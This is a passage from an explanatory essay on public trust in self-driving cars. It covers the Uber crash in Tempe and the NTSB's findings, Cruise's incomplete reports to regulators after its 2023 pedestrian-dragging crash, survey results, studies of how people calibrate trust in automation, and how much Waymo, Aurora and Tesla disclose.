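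The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system would have prevented the crash in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The operator was the remaining safeguard, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash. About five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem.

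The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to deal with complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The other factors the NTSB listed were Arizona's lack of oversight and the woman's crossing, probably under the influence of drugs.

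Uber's trust in its operator had the same flaw as the passenger's trust after ten smooth rides. No colleague had reported her, she had never been disciplined, and she had received an award for her performance in late 2017. But Uber rarely checked the recordings, so her file would have been just as clean whether she watched the road or her phone.

An outside assessor could have found the main software fault without reading any code, by asking how the car would respond to someone crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber knew about this hazard, because it used motorised dummies to train its operators for it. The question is obvious with hindsight, and a real assessor might have asked other questions instead. However, Arizona did not require an application for tests with a person in the car, so nobody outside the company had to ask anything. Uber had changed how the software tracked pedestrians and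 turned the Volvo's emergency braking back on by the time it resumed testing in December 2018.

Safety self-assessments were voluntary at the time. The NTSB wanted companies to be required to submit one before testing on public roads, and it wanted NHTSA to evaluate each submission.

### Cruise in San Francisco

In Tempe, nobody outside the company checked the system before the crash, whereas the Cruise case is mainly about what a company told others afterwards. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven Nissan threw a woman into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling over, and had not detected that she was underneath. According to Cruise, an error in the car's map contributed, because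 the car was already in the outermost lane and did not need to move over. Pulling over is normally a good way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it caused further harm.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated the company's response, and Cruise (2024) filed its report with a state regulator. Cruise's first press statement, at 12:53 a.m., left out the dragging because the people who wrote it didn't know about it yet. At 3:45 a.m. an engineering director posted in the company's crisis channel that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees had been told before Cruise met officials later that day. What each audience then learned from Cruise varied:

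| Audience | What Cruise provided |
|---|---|
| Journalists | A video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman |
| NHTSA | A spoken summary and a written report that both left out the dragging, and a copy of the full video within hours |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles | A video, over a connection that may have failed, with no spoken mention of the dragging |
| City transport, police and fire departments | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise's employees |

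The Department of Motor Vehicles said that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It found that managers were preoccupied with correcting news reports that blamed Cruise for the first collision, and had intended to let the video "speak for itself". It criticised Cruise's poor leadership and "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them.

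That conclusion deserves some caution, because the law firm's clients were Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and the firm did not interview the regulators. Bryant Walker Smith noted that the report describes Cruise's internal discussions at length but none at General Motors (*On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, 2024). In November 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The inquiry's conclusion and the charge don't strictly contradict each other, because Cruise's summary of the inquiry refers to the spoken briefings and the charge concerned the written report. But someone who read only the company's inquiry would have a milder view of Cruise's conduct.

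Cruise paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if the company breaks the terms. NHTSA imposed a civil penalty of $1.5 million, and Cruise amended four crash reports. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) collected $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) describes as the maximum of $7,500 a day for the 15 days Cruise withheld information. Cruise had first proposed $75,000, according to a CPUC ruling. SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian-Dragging Incident, But Avoids Independent Investigation* (2024) reports that the commission rejected calls for an independent investigation and that Cruise paid the woman $8 million.

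The three penalties come to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of that settlement. Fines of this size would hardly deter a company spending heavily to expand. Losing the permit hurt Cruise far more, because it stopped driving nationwide and its chief executive left. A regulator's power to suspend a service therefore probably does more to keep a company truthful than its power to fine.

Cruise was right that the Nissan had caused the first collision. But a developer can mislead people by choosing which true statements to make, so honesty about each fact isn't enough to justify trust. Open data isn't enough either, unless somebody examines it. NHTSA had the full video on the first day, but the written report Cruise filed ten days after the crash was still incomplete.

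Waymo's account of the Santa Monica crash rests partly on the company's own model of an attentive driver, but outside investigators also have a chance to test that account. The NTSB has been investigating, with Waymo and the local police as parties to the investigation, and intends to reach its own conclusion about the probable cause.

### What people tell surveys

Americans seem to want this kind of checking. In January 2026, Consumer Reports surveyed 2,228 adults in the United States, and 89% said that companies should have to tell regulators about collisions and other incidents that jeopardise safety. In its December 2024 survey of 2,130 adults, 52% wanted their local government to keep the power to decide whether and how self-driving cars may use local roads, and 21% did not. In the same survey, 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to ensure that the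 cars detect and respond to people, vehicles and objects as well as a human driver would.

With samples of this size, chance would move the results by only about two percentage points. The wording probably affected them more. Few people would oppose a test that, as described, "would ensure" that cars see as well as humans, and the question apparently mentioned no cost or delay. Consumer Reports also campaigns for stricter rules. Even so, 89% support for reporting would be hard to explain by wording alone.

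These questions measure how much checking people want, not how much they trust the cars. When AAA, the American motoring organisation, asked drivers about trust directly in early 2025, 13% said they would trust a self-driving vehicle to carry them, and about six in ten said they were afraid to ride in one. The question covered self-driving vehicles in general, so the answers don't show how many people distrust cars with a good record. People who have seen no evidence about a particular fleet are right to withhold their trust, even if the fleet later proves safe.

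To measure calibration, a survey would have to name a fleet and a city, ask people how many injury crashes they expect per million miles, and compare their answers with the fleet's record there. It could then ask the same question about a fleet with a higher injury-crash rate. If people gave the same answer for both fleets, their trust would not reflect the difference in safety.

### Whether explanations and rides improve calibration

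Companies often try to earn trust by explaining what the car is doing, such as with a screen showing the pedestrians it has detected. An explanation improves calibration if it raises trust in safe cars and lowers it in unsafe ones. Suppose people rate their trust in a safe car at 6 out of 10 and in an unsafe one at 5. If explanations raise the ratings to 8 and 7, people trust both cars more but are no better at telling them apart. If the ratings change to 8 and 3, calibration has improved. An experiment that tests only the safe car can't distinguish these results.

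In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Mary Dzindolet and colleagues had students look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid, which was reliable in some versions and unreliable in others. After seeing the aid make mistakes, students distrusted even the reliable versions. When the researchers explained why the aid might make mistakes, students trusted and relied on it more, even when it was unreliable. The experiment used photographs, not cars, but it suggests that a good explanation of a fault can make people too willing to overlook it.

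In *The More You Know* (2020), Johannes Kraus and colleagues had people ride in a simulated automated car and rate their trust in it repeatedly. Trust rose steadily while nothing went wrong, fell after a malfunction, and recovered during the error-free driving that followed. Telling people in advance about the system's abilities and limits prevented the drop in trust that otherwise followed a request to take over driving.

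The advance information seems to have improved the calibration of trust, because a request to take over is part of how such a car works and is no reason for alarm. The recovery of trust after a malfunction is more worrying, because nobody had repaired the car and a few smooth minutes were almost no evidence about whether the fault would return. Robotaxi passengers don't have to take over, so the results may not fully apply to them.

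People who readily trust automation can still monitor it carefully. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation noticed 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers noticed 18.7%. They suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. But the NTSB's review of the research found that people generally notice failures less often when failures are rare, so a test operator may become less attentive as the car improves. Good rides in a robotaxi might also make people too relaxed in their own cars, where the automation may only assist the driver.

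### Disclosure and trade secrets

Companies have good reasons to keep some things private. A rival could copy a sensor design or a training method, and a prankster who knew what makes a car stop could block a street. But much of the information the public needs would be of little use to rivals or pranksters. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage by city and has kept growing, which is evidence that other operators could publish theirs without serious harm.

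Companies can also publish technical findings without giving away their technology. Cruise released an engineering firm's analysis of the San Francisco crash with confidential business information removed. Readers could still learn that the car had misidentified the type of collision and that its map was wrong, so other developers could check their own software for the same faults.

If some material has to stay secret, an independent reviewer could read all of it in confidence and publish her conclusions, together with a list of the subjects the company withheld. This works only if the company doesn't decide alone what counts as secret. Otherwise it could withhold anything embarrassing, and readers could not tell whether an omission protected an invention or hid a fault.

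Voluntary disclosure also penalises candid companies. If one operator reports every scrape and another reports nothing, the first will seem more dangerous to anyone who judges safety by the number of news stories. Requiring every operator to report its mileage and the same types of incident removes that disadvantage.

What the public can read today varies greatly between operators:

| Operator | Published | Not published |
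|---|---|---|
| Waymo | The method behind its safety case, its release criteria, and crash counts with mileage | The case itself, and its targets and results for each release |
| Aurora | The top four levels of claims in its framework | The evidence for those claims |
| Tesla | A total of autonomous miles for its robotaxis | How many of those miles were driverless, and its answers to NHTSA about the Cybercab |

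Waymo's data can justify a Phoenix passenger's trust that the car is less likely than a human driver to injure someone on a city street. She has to rely on people who have analysed the data, but they would probably have noticed if the cars were as dangerous as human drivers. She has no comparable reason to trust Waymo's latest software release around school buses, because she can't see how it did in the company's own tests. A passenger in a Tesla robotaxi in Austin may be just as safe, but Tesla has so far published too little for them to know.
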